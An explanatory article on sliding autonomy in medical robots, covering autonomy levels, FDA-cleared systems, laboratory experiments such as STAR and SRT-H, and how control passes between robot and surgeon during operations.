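# Sliding autonomy in medical robots: transferring control between robot and surgeon

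## What sliding autonomy is and how much autonomy medical robots have

Sliding autonomy, sometimes called adjustable or flexible autonomy, means that a robot's share of control can change during a procedure. With a medical robot, a surgeon has the rest of the control, and the two may take turns moving an instrument or move it together. Engineers developed the idea for space missions. Surgery has been slower to use it because most surgical robots still make only the movements that a surgeon's hand commands.

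In a hypothetical operation with sliding autonomy, a surgeon sits at a console near the patient and marks a line for the robot to sew along to close a cut in the bowel. The robot sews by itself while the surgeon watches on a screen. Halfway along, blood from a vessel behind the tissue hides the needle. The surgeon stops the robot and uses the hand controls to steer the instruments to the vessel and clamp it. When the view is clear, the surgeon restarts the robot, and it finishes the stitching.

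While the robot sews, it has task autonomy, meaning it carries out one defined step by itself under the surgeon's supervision. The surgeon clamps the vessel by teleoperation, moving hand controls at a console while the robot's instruments copy the motion. Any change in who moves the instrument is a transfer of control. The bleeding leads to a takeover, a transfer from robot to surgeon. Here the surgeon starts it, but a robot could also start one by detecting the blood, stopping and alerting the surgeon. Restarting the stitching is a handback, a transfer from surgeon to robot.

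In shared control, surgeon and robot both influence the same instrument at the same time, which does not happen in the scene. Yip and Das (2017), in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery*, give the example of the Steady Hand robot from Johns Hopkins University, which is used for very fine work such as retinal surgery. The surgeon moves the instrument, and the robot adds an opposing force in proportion to the force it senses at the tip. The resulting motion combines the two and has less tremor.

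### Where the term came from

In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) expected that a Mars crew would want to control rovers and life-support systems in more or less detail depending on the situation. The term "sliding autonomy" was in print by 2004, when Brookshire, Singh and Simmons used it in *Preliminary Results in Sliding Autonomy for Coordinated Teams* to describe three robots that docked the ends of a hanging beam and could accept an operator's help when something went wrong.

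"Sliding autonomy" and "adjustable autonomy" mean nearly the same thing. In a footnote to *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006) explain that they prefer "sliding" because "adjustable" suggests to them that somebody fixes the level of autonomy before work begins. They wanted a word for control that moves back and forth during the work, which is also the sense that matters in an operation.

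Their experiment shows why sliding autonomy appealed to engineers. Three robots built a square frame out of beams under full teleoperation, full autonomy, and two kinds of sliding autonomy. In one sliding regime the operator could step in only when the robots requested help, and in the other at any time. The fully autonomous team was faster than the teleoperated one but less reliable. Both sliding regimes were nearly as fast as full autonomy and required less work from the operator than teleoperation. It is doubtful how far these results carry over to surgery, because a surgeon can't leave a vessel bleeding while working out what went wrong, as an operator can with a beam that has missed its socket.

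### Levels 0 to 5

A robot's level of autonomy is a rating of how much it plans and does without a human, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Yang, Cambias and colleagues proposed this scale for medical robots in *Medical robotics* (2017), noting that self-driving cars already had one. Later authors have adapted it in different ways.

At level 0 the robot only follows commands. Yang and colleagues include teleoperated robots in this level, even those that scale down the surgeon's hand motion, because the robot still makes the motion the surgeon wanted. The usual example is the da Vinci, Intuitive Surgical's robot for keyhole surgery, which the surgeon controls from a console.

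At level 1, robot assistance, the robot guides or restrains a motion that the surgeon makes and controls throughout. For example, a surgeon using Stryker's Mako, a robotic arm for joint replacement, moves the cutting tool through the bone. The arm pushes back when the tool reaches a virtual barrier, a software limit that resists or stops motion into a region.

Level 2 is task autonomy. An example is the AquaBeam, made by Procept BioRobotics, which removes prostate tissue with a high-pressure water jet. The surgeon outlines the tissue on an ultrasound image, and the machine cuts it away by itself.

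At level 3, conditional autonomy, the robot also makes the plan, which the surgeon approves or changes. Think Surgical's TSolution One fits a plan to the anatomy of the patient's knee or hip and then mills the bone for an implant, while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor.

A level 4 robot would also make medical decisions, under a doctor's supervision. Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics*, found no concrete example. The nearest prototype they describe operated on a phantom, an artificial stand-in for tissue. A probe on a da Vinci arm pressed along the surface until it located a hidden lump, and the robot then cut the lump out and closed the incision with surgical glue, all without an operator's help. It removed the lump in half of the attempts.

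A Level 5 robot would perform whole operations without needing a human. Yang and colleagues described this as science fiction in 2017, and nobody has built such a robot since.

The distinction between levels 1 and 2 is the important one for sliding autonomy, because a surgeon who always controls the robot continuously has nothing to take over. Yang and colleagues describe the step between these levels as a change from continuous to discrete control. Up to level 1 the surgeon steers all the time, while from level 2 the surgeon starts a task, watches and intervenes if necessary. Attanasio and colleagues draw the arrangement from level 2 as a switch that connects the robot to either the surgeon or the machine.

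### A level is not an answer to "who has control now?"

A level of autonomy describes a device or one of its functions, but control can change from moment to moment during an operation, so one robot can work at more than one level. Attanasio and colleagues describe a colonoscopy robot that steers a magnetic endoscope from outside the body. For most of the examination the doctor teleoperates it with some guidance from the software, which is level 1. Bending the tip backwards to look behind a fold is very hard to do by hand, because the doctor would have to predict how the magnetic field should change. An algorithm takes control for this manoeuvre, and the robot is at level 2 until the bend is complete. Yip and Das list EndoBot, a prototype for keyhole surgery that offers direct control, shared control and supervised autonomy.

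A single number for such a robot's autonomy indicates the most it can do alone, but not how long it works at that level during an operation. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review from October 2026, similarly treats autonomy as a property of single tasks and only rarely of a whole procedure.

### Forty-nine cleared robots

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) provide the best count of real products by level of autonomy in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*. They searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases for clearances from 2015 to 2023, screened 37,981 records and identified 49 distinct robots. They assigned each robot the level of its most autonomous function.

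Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were at level 1, four at level 2, three at level 3 and none at level 4 or 5. None could be at level 0, because the review reserves it for devices with no robotic equipment. Teleoperated robots therefore count as level 1 here but as level 0 in the original scale, so figures from different studies may not be directly comparable.

Rating robots by their highest function puts quite different robots together at level 2. The Senhance, a robot for keyhole surgery, is rated level 2 and its listed features include automated camera control, but the surgeon still moves the operating instruments from a console. The TMINI, a handheld tool for knee surgery, is also rated level 2. It follows a plan made from a scan and corrects for the movement of the surgeon's hand, so the surgeon and robot act on the tool together. This is shared control by the definitions above, regardless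 of the robot's level.

The three robots at level 3 are the TSolution One, the Mona Lisa prostate biopsy robot, and a machine that harvests hair follicles for transplant. The Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples, then automatically positions a needle guide and a depth stop. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review from January 2026, repeats the figure of 6% at level 3 and gives suturing as an example of what such systems can do, although none of these three robots sutures.

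Most of this autonomy is programmed, not learned from data. FDA documents mentioned machine learning for only two of the 49 robots, where it helped match scans to the patient, move the camera and take measurements. Clinical test data accompanied 19 of the robots, including all three at level 3 and three of the four at level 2. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because, it says, every cleared system needs the surgeon's direct and continuous control, but seven systems no longer fit that description according to Lee and colleagues' ratings.

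### Why the same machine gets different ratings

Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, use a scale with the same six levels but rate autonomy very differently. On their view, surgeons accepted autonomous machines long ago without calling them that. They place laser eye surgery at level 4 because the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. They place robotic bone milling at level 4 for the same reason, along with radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain. They add that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators work at level 5 "in all but name", because these devices sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved.

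Gumbs and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues on what the machines do, but not on which part of the work determines the level of autonomy. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) sets out the four functions into which IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment, divides autonomy: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Gumbs and colleagues look mainly at execution. In each of their surgical examples, the machine, not the surgeon's hand, alters the tissue. Lee and colleagues give most weight to generating and selecting the plan. They place a bone mill that drafts a plan for the surgeon to revise and approve at level 3. To reach level 4, it would have to choose the best plan itself and make minor changes to it during the operation, with the surgeon only approving and supervising.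 An eye laser that runs on parameters from the surgeon would fit their level 2, two levels below where Gumbs and colleagues put it.

Differences in scope explain more of the gap. Lee and colleagues counted only machines that move or position an instrument entering the body, so they left out robotic radiation therapy, which needs no incision. Their criterion would also exclude pacemakers, which don't manipulate a surgical instrument.

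| Machine | Lee and colleagues | Gumbs and colleagues | Attanasio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot (da Vinci) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| CorPath, for steering wires in blood vessels | 2 | not rated | 1 |
| AquaBeam water jet | 2 | not rated | 2 |
| Bone-milling robot | 3 | 4 | not rated |
| Radiosurgery robot | excluded | 4 | not rated |
| Laser eye surgery | not rated | 4 | not rated |

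CorPath, which can rotate a guidewire automatically as the doctor pulls the wire back, is a small example of the same problem. Attanasio and colleagues discuss this as assistance to the doctor's own movement, while Lee and colleagues treat the robot's automated movements as a separate task. It is harder to explain why a table of milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* rates the da Vinci at level 0 for its approval in 2000 and at level 2 for throat operations in 2005, since a surgeon drives its arms in both cases.

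Lee and colleagues' stricter reading of the levels is more useful for deciding who should do what in an operation. Level 4 suggests a machine that can cope when the anatomy differs from the plan, but an eye laser or a bone mill can't choose a new operation. Attanasio and colleagues would call much of this behaviour automatic, meaning that it is predictable and can absorb small variations but is liable to fail when they grow. But Gumbs and colleagues are right that a level 2 machine may be cutting tissue with nobody's hand on the tool, which the stricter reading can obscure. The surgeon needs a way to stop the machine whatever its level.

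A robot's level of autonomy also doesn't closely follow from what it could do. The Mako and Think Surgical's older bone-milling robot, ROBODOC, both prepare bone for implants, but the surgeon pushes the Mako's cutter, while ROBODOC moves its own. Yip and Das see little technological reason for the surgeon to hold the tool. They attribute the difference mostly to the FDA approval process and to how much of the procedure seemed safe to give to a computer.

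### In hospitals and in laboratories in late 2026

Robotic surgery is still normally teleoperated. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that Intuitive's newest model, the da Vinci 5, received European clearance in September for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces through the hand controls. These instruments give the surgeon better information but don't transfer any control to the robot. The October colonoscopy review also places most clinical robots at the lower levels of autonomy.

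Robots were already performing programmed autonomous steps on patients in 1992, when ROBODOC prepared thigh bones for hip replacements, according to the milestones in *Autonomous Robotic Surgery*. Yip and Das explain that automation came early to orthopaedics because bone is stiff, so a plan made from a scan still fits when the operation starts. Soft tissue shifts and stretches, but the AquaBeam can operate on the prostate because it works from live ultrasound. Attanasio and colleagues expect this approach to be hard to extend to places where the target deforms or is difficult to see.

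Robots like the one in the opening scene, which handle soft tissue by themselves and adapt as it changes, are still confined to the laboratory. The best-known result is from Johns Hopkins, where a robot trained on videos of surgeons completed the clipping and cutting steps of gallbladder removal on eight organs outside the body. Nordqvist stresses that this is preclinical work, without the bleeding and movement of a living patient. According to Mewburn Ellis' *No Hands on Deck*, a surgical robot called Toumai removed the gallbladder of a live pig, using a model trained on 23,000 recorded operations. It completed 88% of the steps at the first attempt and the rest with minimal correction. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from a second-hand account of a company's own experiment.

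The humanoid robots that operated at the University of California San Diego in 2026 were teleoperated, as the title of UC San Diego's *Surgeons use teleoperated humanoid robots to perform live surgery* shows, and the patients were animals. No public account has turned up of a robot performing a learned autonomous step on a human patient. It may still have happened, since companies do not always announce a first use and can add new software functions to machines that hospitals already own.

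## Dividing a procedure between robot and surgeon

To share an operation with a robot, a team must first list the tasks involved. Surgeons already think in phases. To remove a gallbladder, they pass instruments through small cuts in the abdomen, expose the two tubes connected to the gallbladder (the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which carries blood), clip and cut those tubes, peel the gallbladder off the liver and take it out.

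A robot needs a more detailed list of tasks. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the clipping and cutting phase alone into 17. The robot grips the neck of the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same to the other tube. After each clip and each cut, the instrument returns to a home position so that someone can load a clip or change the tool. These returns account for eight of the 17 tasks, so only nine are surgical steps.

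### Which steps suit a robot

When a team decides whether to give a step to a robot, the most important factors are how predictably the tissue behaves, how well the robot can sense it, whether anyone could undo a mistake, and how fast a person could intervene.

*Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters that soft tissue shifts. The robot cut tumours out of artificial kidneys made from hydrogel, a water-based gel, while a suction gripper pulled the tumour away from the kidney. In one version, the robot scanned the kidney once, then assumed that the tumour kept its shape and moved with the gripper. All four attempts failed. The robot cut into the tumour in three, and the supervisor halted the other because two tools came too close together. In the other version, the robot scanned the kidney again before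 planning each cut, and it removed the whole tumour in all eight attempts. The gel stretched as soon as the suction came on, so a single scan taken beforehand missed the change.

Sensing that works well in one setting may not work in another. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained software to recognise the current phase of an appendix removal from endoscope video. In live rabbits, where the endoscope's view differed from the one in training, the software agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. Objects in front of the camera can also make sensing less precise. When Kilmer and colleagues put surgical instruments in view of their depth camera, the spread in the robot's estimates of the tumour's position rose from 0.49 mm to 1.85 mm. Fake blood raised it less, to 0.78 mm.

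A robot can correct some mistakes in a few seconds. If its gripper misses the gallbladder, it can try again. But a cut into a kidney tumour may leave cancer cells behind or spread them, and the surgeon may not find out until a pathologist examines the tissue hours or days later. How serious a mistake is depends on the purpose of the operation as well as the organ. Kilmer and colleagues mention an earlier robot that removed tumour from a blocked airway, where the aim was to let the patient breathe and it was acceptable to leave some tumour behind.

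How long a supervisor has to step in depends partly on how fast the robot moves. The kidney robot cut at 2 mm per second and aimed to leave 6 mm of healthy tissue around the tumour. At an average point on the cut, the supervisor would therefore have had about three seconds to react if the blade turned inwards. At the closest points, where the layer was only about 2 mm thick, that fell to about one second.

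These considerations can conflict. Cutting the cystic duct is quick and easy for the surgeon to see, but irreversible. Moving the camera raises few conflicts, since a bad view does no harm if the surgeon notices it and stops operating. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review, recommends starting with the camera and exposure (holding tissue out of the way), because these relieve the surgeon of routine work without taking over surgical judgement. Exposure needs more caution than the camera, because a robot that pulls too hard can tear the liver.

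### Sewing bowel, with some help

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) was the best-known early attempt to have a robot perform a step of soft-tissue surgery. In 2016 it sewed together the cut ends of pig intestine, in the laboratory and inside an anaesthetised pig. Strickland reports in *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that its stitches were more even and more resistant to leaks than those of experienced surgeons. The robot planned its own stitches and adjusted the plan as the bowel moved.

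People helped in about 40% of the trials, in one case by holding the thread. The robot finished the other 60% by itself, but even in those trials people had first placed fluorescent markers in the bowel for its camera to follow. The 40% is a share of trials, not stitches, so a single touch of the thread could put a trial in that group, and the figure probably overstates how much of the sewing depended on people.

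The researchers thought this help realistically showed how surgeons and robots would share an operation. Blake Hannaford, a surgical roboticist at the University of Washington, raised the more basic objection that surgeons often join bowel with a stapler in seconds. A step can be technically suitable for a robot without being worth giving to one.

A keyhole version of STAR followed in 2022. Yee and colleagues say STAR achieved autonomy in live animals using hand-built planners and markers, whereas later robots learn from demonstrations. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026), by other engineers, reverses the roles by testing robots that manage the thread while a surgeon sews.

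### Clipping and cutting a gallbladder

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave the 17 gallbladder tasks to a robot that had learned them from demonstrations. The team, mostly from Johns Hopkins and Stanford, used a da Vinci robot and divided the control software into two layers. A planner chooses the next step and outputs it as an instruction in English. A lower-level program, called a policy, then converts images and the instruction into movements of the arms.

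The planner runs every three seconds on the five latest images from the endoscope. It produces a task instruction, such as placing the second clip on the left tube, and a corrective instruction, such as "move the left gripper closer to me". It also flags whether the robot needs correcting. If it does, the lower policy receives the corrective instruction, and otherwise it receives the task instruction. The policy combines the instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the instruments, and generates roughly the next two seconds of movement.

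The training data contained more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in all, from 34 pig gallbladders. Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident recorded both ordinary attempts and recoveries, in which they deliberately put an instrument in a bad position and then corrected it.

The robot completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders it had not seen in training, correcting its own errors without human help. Videos on the *SRT-H* project page show the clip applier heading for both tubes at once until the planner redirects it to one. In other videos, the applier overshoots or the gripper misses the gallbladder, and the robot recovers.

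According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the experiment, the planner chose the right next task 97% of the time and judged correctly whether a correction was needed 95% of the time. It chose the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. That accuracy is tolerable for a missed grip, because a new instruction arrives three seconds later, but it would be much less tolerable during a cut.

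"Without human intervention" has a narrow meaning here. The robot paused for people to load clips and change tools. People had also exposed the duct and artery when they prepared the training organs, and in a real operation that dissection is a large part of the surgeon's work. A third robot arm held each organ in a fixed position. Hansen and colleagues also left out about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct. A surgeon who finds such anatomy during an operation can't turn the patient away, so a hospital version would need to recognise it and leave the step to the surgeon.

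In a preliminary comparison, the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved its instruments less, and did so more smoothly. For this test the team modified the instruments to make the same motions without clipping or cutting, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same tissue. Because the organs were outside the body, the team used red dye to imitate blood, and the robot was still able to work.

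Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that the robot could correct itself and that a surgeon would also supervise it. The experiment did not test that arrangement because no surgeon needed to step in.

### Approving a cut before the robot makes it

Several members of the gallbladder team, including Krieger, also worked on the kidney robot, but they designed it in nearly the opposite way. Kilmer and colleagues argue that a system like SRT-H depends on noticing and fixing errors, but with a tumour, an error may not be noticeable until the damage is permanent. They therefore put the human check before each cut.

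The kidney robot's depth camera scans the surface of the kidney, and a neural network estimates where the tumour and the surrounding layer of healthy tissue lie underneath. The robot plans a cut and shows it on a screen. If the supervisor approves, the robot makes the cut; otherwise, it scans the kidney again and makes a new plan. In eight operations on models of four patients' kidneys, the robot made 77 cuts, none of which entered a tumour.

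The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, including eight times in one operation and none in two others. Usually, the software had mistaken part of the background for kidney, so its picture of the anatomy looked wrong to the supervisor. Nobody tried out the rejected plans, so it is impossible to tell how many would have cut into a tumour. The 77 good cuts were therefore a joint result of the robot and supervisor.

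People also switched on the cutting current by hand, and an assistant kept control of the power cable to cut off the current in an emergency. On one kidney the suction gripper lost its hold three times and someone had to reattach it. In a real patient, a surgeon would also have to open the abdomen, clamp the blood vessels, repair the kidney and close up. The gel kidneys did not bleed, and the robot has no routine for controlling bleeding.

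The robot averaged 12 minutes, compared with 3 minutes and 46 seconds for a surgeon who operated on one model of each kidney with scissors. Kilmer and colleagues attributed the delay mainly to the arm moving back and forth between scanning and cutting. The extra eight minutes would matter in a patient because the kidney usually has no blood supply during this step. The robot kept further from the tumour than the surgeon, whose closest cuts came within 0.6 mm of it on average, but it removed more than twice as much tissue. The surgeon was not aiming for a 6 mm layer, so these differences don't show which of them cuts better.

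### The surgeon chooses the phase and the robot moves

Yee and colleagues divided the work in a third way, in live rabbits. Two robot arms with ordinary keyhole instruments removed the appendix, using electric current to cut. The robot had learned from 849 demonstrations that a surgeon performed on other live rabbits with hand-held instruments fitted with sensors.

In each operation the surgeon positioned the instruments, handed control to the robot and pressed a key to indicate the phase: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching with the cutting instrument, or cutting. The surgeon could take control back at any moment. The robot finished the job in three of four rabbits, moving the instruments by itself for 15 to 34 seconds. In the fourth, one arm started in an awkward joint position, so a safety controller stopped it before it reached any tissue, and the surgeon completed the operation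 by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

The gallbladder robot's software chose the next task, but here the surgeon had to choose it because the phase-recognition software had failed. In an earlier simulation, the robot got as far as closing its jaws on the appendix without a safety violation in 81% of attempts when it was given the correct phase, but in only 25% when the phase came from software trained on the demonstration videos. Having the correct phase therefore made a large difference, and it is reasonable to ask a surgeon who is already watching to supply it with a few key presses.

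The rabbit result is better evidence about living tissue than the gallbladder experiment, but it is weaker evidence about long operations because it covers under a minute of robot movement per animal, on one day. It also suggests that training on dead tissue is a poor substitute for training on living tissue. Training on cadavers beforehand helped only when the team used few of the demonstrations from live animals, and made almost no difference when it used half or all of them.

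### One instrument each

A team can also divide an operation by instrument, so that surgeon and robot work at the same time. In surgery on the retina, the surgeon usually holds a needle or forceps in one hand and a light in the other. In *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot‐Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model*, Marinho, Koyama and colleagues (2025) gave the light to a robot. The surgeon steered the needle by teleoperation, and the robot moved the light only when necessary to keep the needle's tip lit. The researchers call this shared autonomy, although surgeon and robot control different instruments.

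The study compared having the robot handle the light with operating by hand and with teleoperating both instruments. Six eye surgeons, each with more than ten years' experience, touched a needle to five targets on the back of an artificial eye, five times with each method. Twelve engineering students did the same task ten times, each using only one of the methods. The surgeons were more accurate when the robot handled the light. The students who used that method reached a consistent accuracy sooner than the other students, and their workload, which they rated on a standard questionnaire, fell faster.

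In a separate test, the robot controlled both instruments and judged the needle's distance from the retina by its shadow. It was about as accurate as the surgeons. So on this task, giving the robot the light helped, but giving it the needle as well did not clearly improve accuracy. The test was simple, and the eye never moved. All the surgeons did the manual version last, so practice or tiredness may have affected that comparison.

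The same kind of division could work in gallbladder removal, where an assistant normally holds the liver up while the surgeon operates beneath it. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a robot that does this in a simulated operation. The robot lifts the liver into three positions and maintains tension while a surgeon separates the gallbladder with a hook.

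### What surgeons gain and lose by delegating

Surgeons may not want to hand over a task just because someone else can do it faster. In *NeuroClick*, Hummel, Burzer and colleagues (2026) asked 20 neurosurgeons to perform a simulated tissue removal under a microscope. In one condition, the surgeons told an assistant how to adjust the microscope. In the other, they adjusted it themselves, hands-free, by clicking their teeth, which a sensor in the ear detected.

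The surgeons finished faster when they delegated to an assistant, but they rated autonomous control higher when they used the tooth clicks. Workload, ease of use and the number of errors did not differ significantly. The assistant was available throughout the test, which probably made delegation look better than it would in a hospital, where an assistant is not always available. In earlier interviews, six of ten specialists said that depending on other staff restricted their autonomy.

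The assistant in the study was a person who, unlike a robot, could be called away but could also ask what the surgeon meant, so the result may not carry over to robots. Still, the study gives a reason not to choose a division of work on speed alone. The surgeons' preferences also varied with their training and the situation.

*Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance* argues for choosing the level of autonomy separately for each task. Colonoscopy combines physical work, such as pushing and twisting the scope through the bowel, with searching for small growths and deciding what to do about them. Randomised trials support software that points out possible growths on the screen, while most robots that move the scope are prototypes or have had only small trials in patients. A single level of autonomy for the whole examination would therefore be too low for the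 software or too high for the robots.

The review also warns that assistance tends to shift work instead of removing it. A robot that pushes the scope may spare the doctor's wrists and shoulders but leave the doctor watching a screen, monitoring the robot and staying ready to resume control. Detection software may change where doctors look and make them rely on it too much. A team should therefore count supervision as part of the work when it assigns a task to a robot, because the surgeon gains little if supervising a step is as tiring as performing it.

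### Example: removing a gallbladder

The following division is one possibility for a robot as capable as these laboratory systems. The surgeon sits at a console, and an assistant stands beside the patient with an emergency stop for the robot. The anaesthetist can ask for a halt during any step.

| Step | Who acts | Who watches | Who may stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert the instruments | Surgeon and assistant | Both | Either |
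| Move the camera | Robot | Surgeon | Surgeon or assistant |
| Lift the liver | Robot | Surgeon and assistant | Surgeon, assistant or robot |
| Expose the duct and artery | Surgeon | Assistant | Surgeon; assistant can ask for a pause |
| Confirm which tube is which | Surgeon | Assistant | Either, if in doubt |
| Grip the gallbladder's neck | Robot | Surgeon | Surgeon, assistant or robot |
| Place each clip | Robot | Surgeon | Surgeon, assistant or robot |
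| Load clips and change tools | Assistant, with the robot paused | Surgeon | Either |
| Cut each tube | Robot, once the surgeon approves the position | Surgeon and assistant | Surgeon, assistant or robot |
| Free the gallbladder from the liver | Surgeon cuts while the robot holds tissue | Assistant | Surgeon or assistant; robot can stop its own arm |
| Control bleeding | Surgeon | Assistant | Surgeon; assistant can ask for a pause |
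| Remove the gallbladder and close | Surgeon and assistant | Both | Either |

The surgeon exposes the tubes because this step involves the least predictable tissue and the robot in the gallbladder experiment never did it. Confirming which tube is which takes only a moment, but every later clip and cut depends on it. If the surgeon mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, even a robot that clips and cuts perfectly will cut the wrong duct.

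Cutting is the most debatable row. SRT-H cut both tubes without asking for approval, and a surgeon who has just confirmed the anatomy might find another approval tedious. But a few seconds' delay for each of the two cuts is worthwhile because cuts can't be reversed. Approving every clip as well would add six more interruptions, and the surgeon might soon approve them without looking. It seems better to let the robot place the clips under supervision and have the surgeon inspect them all before approving the cut.

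The assistant needs a stop control because the surgeon at the console sees only what the camera shows, while the assistant can see the robot's arms and the patient. In most rows, stopping should mean holding still, because suddenly letting go of the liver could be as harmful as pulling it. If the surgeon finds an artery that branches or crosses the duct, the surgeon takes back the gripping, clipping and cutting rows, even if the robot has already started on them.

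## Deciding when control should change hands

The gallbladder table assigns every step in advance, but a sudden bleed or an artery in an unexpected place can make the assignment wrong partway through a step. Control then has to shift. The surgeon can decide when, the robot can signal that it needs help, or a rule can continuously adjust how much each contributes to the movement.

### The surgeon decides

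The simplest trigger for a handover is the surgeon's judgement. The surgeon knows things that the robot's cameras don't show, such as the patient's history or a warning from the anaesthetist, and can act on a vague suspicion.

For this to work, the surgeon's command has to override the robot's. *An Open-Source da Vinci X/Xi Instrument Module for Laparoscopic Surgery Research* (McDonough, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a module that mounts da Vinci instruments on a general-purpose robotic arm. Either software or the surgeon's foot pedals can switch on the electric current that cuts or seals tissue, but the pedals take priority. The module also records the source of each request. In a bench test, it logged all 12 on and off events from six pedal presses.

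Control of the electrical current can be transferred separately from control of movement. In the rabbit operations by Yee and colleagues, the robot moved the instruments and could also fire the current, but only if the software's output passed a threshold twice in a row, the cutting instrument's jaw was closed, the system was armed, and an operator's safety switch allowed it. The operator could therefore withhold the current while letting the robot move.

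A surgeon may notice trouble too late, especially after the robot has worked well for a long time. The surgeon may also hand control back to a robot that isn't ready for it. Before each handback in the rabbit operations, the surgeon compared six measurements of the instruments with their usual range in the training demonstrations. All six were in range for the first rabbit but only four for the second and third, and the robot still finished those operations. Checking only the instruments can also miss an awkward joint position, like the one that stopped the robot in the fourth rabbit, because the arm can be badly bent even when the instrument is in the right place. It seems sensible to require both the surgeon's decision and an automatic check of the arm before a handback.

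### The robot asks for help

Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a level 4 robot may ask the surgeon to take control or supply information when its uncertainty exceeds the limit for guaranteed safety. *Surgical awareness and autonomy in robot-assisted surgery*, an editorial, similarly argues that robotic assistants should identify situations in which they have too little information to act.

Software can check the camera images for hours without a lapse in attention, but a program that interprets the scene incorrectly may also be wrong about how well it is performing.

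One way to detect trouble is to train several programs on the same demonstrations and compare the movements they propose. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (Empleo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to needle insertion. In an unfamiliar situation, the proposed movements diverge and the system hands control to the surgeon. The team tested the system only in a simulator.

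A monitor that looks for disagreement among several programs can miss failures, because the programs can agree and all be wrong. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared several monitors, including one that measured disagreement among three programs. When the researchers added blood droplets and blur to the camera images, the disagreement monitor detected three of 40 failed runs, while their own monitor detected all 40.

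That monitor learns from successful demonstrations what the camera should show shortly after the robot makes a given series of movements. During a run, it scores how much the actual image differs from this prediction. It raises an alarm if the score exceeds every score from 19 successful runs that the team set aside for calibration. The method needs no examples of failure, which is an advantage in surgery because collecting them on patients could cause harm.

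The team tested the monitor on four tasks, such as picking up a needle and pulling tissue aside. Two were simulated, and two used a da Vinci research robot and artificial tissue. With a camera close to the instrument's tip, it detected 95.6% of 320 failed runs and gave a false alarm in two of 80 successful ones. The alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, leaving the surgeon less time to react.

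The monitor was less reliable on failures that arose naturally, catching 87.8% of them compared with 98.7% of those the researchers caused deliberately. The natural failures are more like what a surgeon would face. With a fixed camera overlooking the scene, the monitor detected only 46.2% of all failures. An endoscope's view is probably closer to the fixed camera's than to that of a camera on an instrument, so a robot without instrument cameras might miss more than half of its failures.

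*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, lists intervention triggered by uncertainty among the immature parts of the field. Another problem is that a robot may ask for help and nobody may answer. Lee and colleagues' definition requires a level 4 robot to be able to finish the procedure without the surgeon's intervention, which is hard to reconcile with asking for help because continuing may be unsafe. The robot needs something safe to do while it waits, and in most steps that means holding still.

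### A rule allocates control: the STAR experiment

The team behind STAR, the bowel-sewing robot, tried a more systematic approach in 2018. They noticed that the robot and a human operator were good at different parts of the same job. According to Maryland Today's *Tag-team Robot Surgery*, the robot was steadier and more accurate at cutting a straight line or a circle. But when there was a lot of blood, it couldn't identify where to cut, while a surgeon could still use judgement and experience.

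*A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018) describes how the team turned this observation into a rule. They first measured how closely the human and the robot each followed a cutting pattern when working alone, then used this data to build a separate confidence model for each. UM Ventures, which markets University of Maryland inventions, also says the confidence measures came from separate manual and autonomous runs. Confidence here means how well the human or robot can be expected to perform under the current conditions, not how sure the surgeon feels.

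An allocation function then used the two confidences to divide control between the robot and the human. The robot should have more control where the line was clear, because it could be expected to cut better there, but control should shift towards the human where blood hid the line. Axel Krieger, who led the research, told Maryland Today that the method allocates control according to how well each can perform the next step, and that the human always keeps ultimate control.

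The team tested the method on samples of pig fat, using an electric cutting tool and a flat pattern partly covered by blood. Cutting accuracy improved by 6.4%, and the operator's work time fell to 44% of what purely manual control required.

Cutting along a pattern drawn on pig fat is an unusually favourable test because anyone can measure how far the cut strays from the pattern. A surgeon separating a gallbladder from the liver has no drawn line to follow, so it is much harder to judge how well the human or the robot performed and to build a confidence model from the result. A model built from past runs also can't account for a surgeon's tiredness on the day unless someone measures it.

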